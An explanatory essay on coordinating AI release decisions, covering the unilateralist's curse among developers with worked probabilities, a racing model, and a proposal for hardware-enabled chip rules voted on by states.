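A strict rule at one company does little good if another company releases a similar system. Suppose five developers can each build essentially the same system, and each has a committee like the hypothetical one. If any developer can release it alone, approval from one of the five committees is enough for the system to be released.

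When several parties can each take an action alone, the one that acts is likely to be the one that most overestimates the action's benefits. This can happen even if all of them care only about the common good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

If the committees make their errors independently, the results are:

| How the five developers decide | Chance that someone releases a safe system | Chance that someone releases an unsafe system |
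|---|---|---|
| Separately, with four votes needed in each committee | 98% | 14% |
| Separately, with all five votes needed in each committee | 60% | 1.2% |
| Jointly, if at least three of the five committees approve (four votes needed in each) | 55% | 0.03% |

Each developer should therefore require stronger evidence of safety before releasing a system than it would if it were the only developer. Wrongly holding back a safe system does less harm when there are other developers, because one of them may well release one. The curse is weaker when developers tend to make the same mistakes. If they all rely on the same test and make identical mistakes, the chance of an unsafe release stays at about 3%, however many developers there are.

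A developer can also learn from what the others do. Suppose its own evidence is right 90% of the time and favours release, which gives odds of 9 to 1 that the system is safe. If four equally reliable competitors have examined the same kind of system and held back because their evidence pointed the other way, the combined odds are 729 to 1 that it is unsafe. If they haven't released the system only because they haven't finished building it, that is much weaker evidence of danger.

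Competition causes another problem, because even a developer that expects a release to do more harm than good may go ahead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts all competitors equally. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of costing each of two developers 200, and otherwise earns the first to release 10. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead compares these results:

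- If it releases first, it expects 9 − 20 = −11.
- If it waits and the rival releases, it expects −20.

The developer therefore releases, although both developers would be better off if neither did. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 400 changes the figures to −31 and −40. The difference is still 9, so the size of the disaster does not affect the choice. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" and finds that a worse disaster widens the range of conditions in which developers release a system despite expecting a loss.

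The example also shows why agreements could help. If one developer knows that the other will wait, it expects −11 from going ahead and zero from waiting, so it waits too. Each therefore needs confidence that its rival is waiting. Tan is less optimistic about a race already under way and proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, or having the winner share its gains. Both remedies depend on strong assumptions about enforcement, and a catastrophe could leave nobody able to collect damages.

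In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor, one executive argued that the company had little reason to bind itself alone while its rivals kept moving quickly. The November delay shows that a company can still hold back alone for several weeks, but stopping indefinitely is much harder.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could let developers combine their evidence before a release. But competitors who vote together may share an interest in lenient standards, so the body would need members who don't profit from releases.

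### Votes among states

An agreement among states could apply one set of rules to all developers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this might work. Each advanced AI chip would contain a secure processor that checks whether the chip's use complies with the agreed rules. To change the rules, states would digitally sign an update to the chips' software.

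In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign a change, which protects each of them from rules that the others design to hold it back. But a veto over new restrictions also protects the state most willing to take risks, whereas in the committee of five, where the proposal is a release, a veto protects the most cautious member.

A restriction that everyone needs is harder to pass when more states have a veto. If each state independently recognises the need 90% of the time, five states will all sign 59% of the time and ten will all sign 35% of the time. If only four of the five have to sign, the restriction passes 92% of the time.

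Aarne and Petrie consider a supermajority rule as an alternative. A change would need k of n votes, and some states might have more votes than others. A state can block a change alone only if it has at least n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, but the other states would then still have the k votes they need. With ten votes and seven needed for a change, a state would need four to block it.

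Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block changes, because a supermajority could, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. They also see an advantage in letting a supermajority overrule one powerful state, which could keep that state from becoming too dominant. States vote largely on their own interests, so no one could tell from the count alone whether a rule mildly benefits many of them while severely harming one.

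Under this design, each ruleset also expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and chips lock down by default if they don't have a new one. This encourages states to update the rules, but it could let one state coerce all the others by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller number of states, such as a majority, extend the current rules when there is no agreement on new ones.

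If an extension rule requires only one signature, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. If two of three blocs must sign, any two can threaten to let the rules expire unless the third makes concessions. The chips could show which rules they are running, but a state might claim to have lost some of its chips.

Expiry would matter less if chips reverted to a restrictive set of basic rules instead of shutting down. People could then keep using AI for most purposes while new research was on hold until there was an agreement. States without a veto might find this easier to accept. However, Aarne and Petrie think major states would still refuse to give up frontier research indefinitely, and expect such a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

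Another proposal would allow the rules to be loosened but never tightened. This would reassure states that fear abuse, but it would prevent new restrictions even if evidence showed that AI is more dangerous than states had thought. It would suit an agreement that starts with strict rules and relaxes them as safety improves.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept a supermajority rule if they are uncertain enough about which of them it will overrule. That uncertainty will probably shrink if one state gains a clear lead in AI, so the rule should be easier to negotiate before then.
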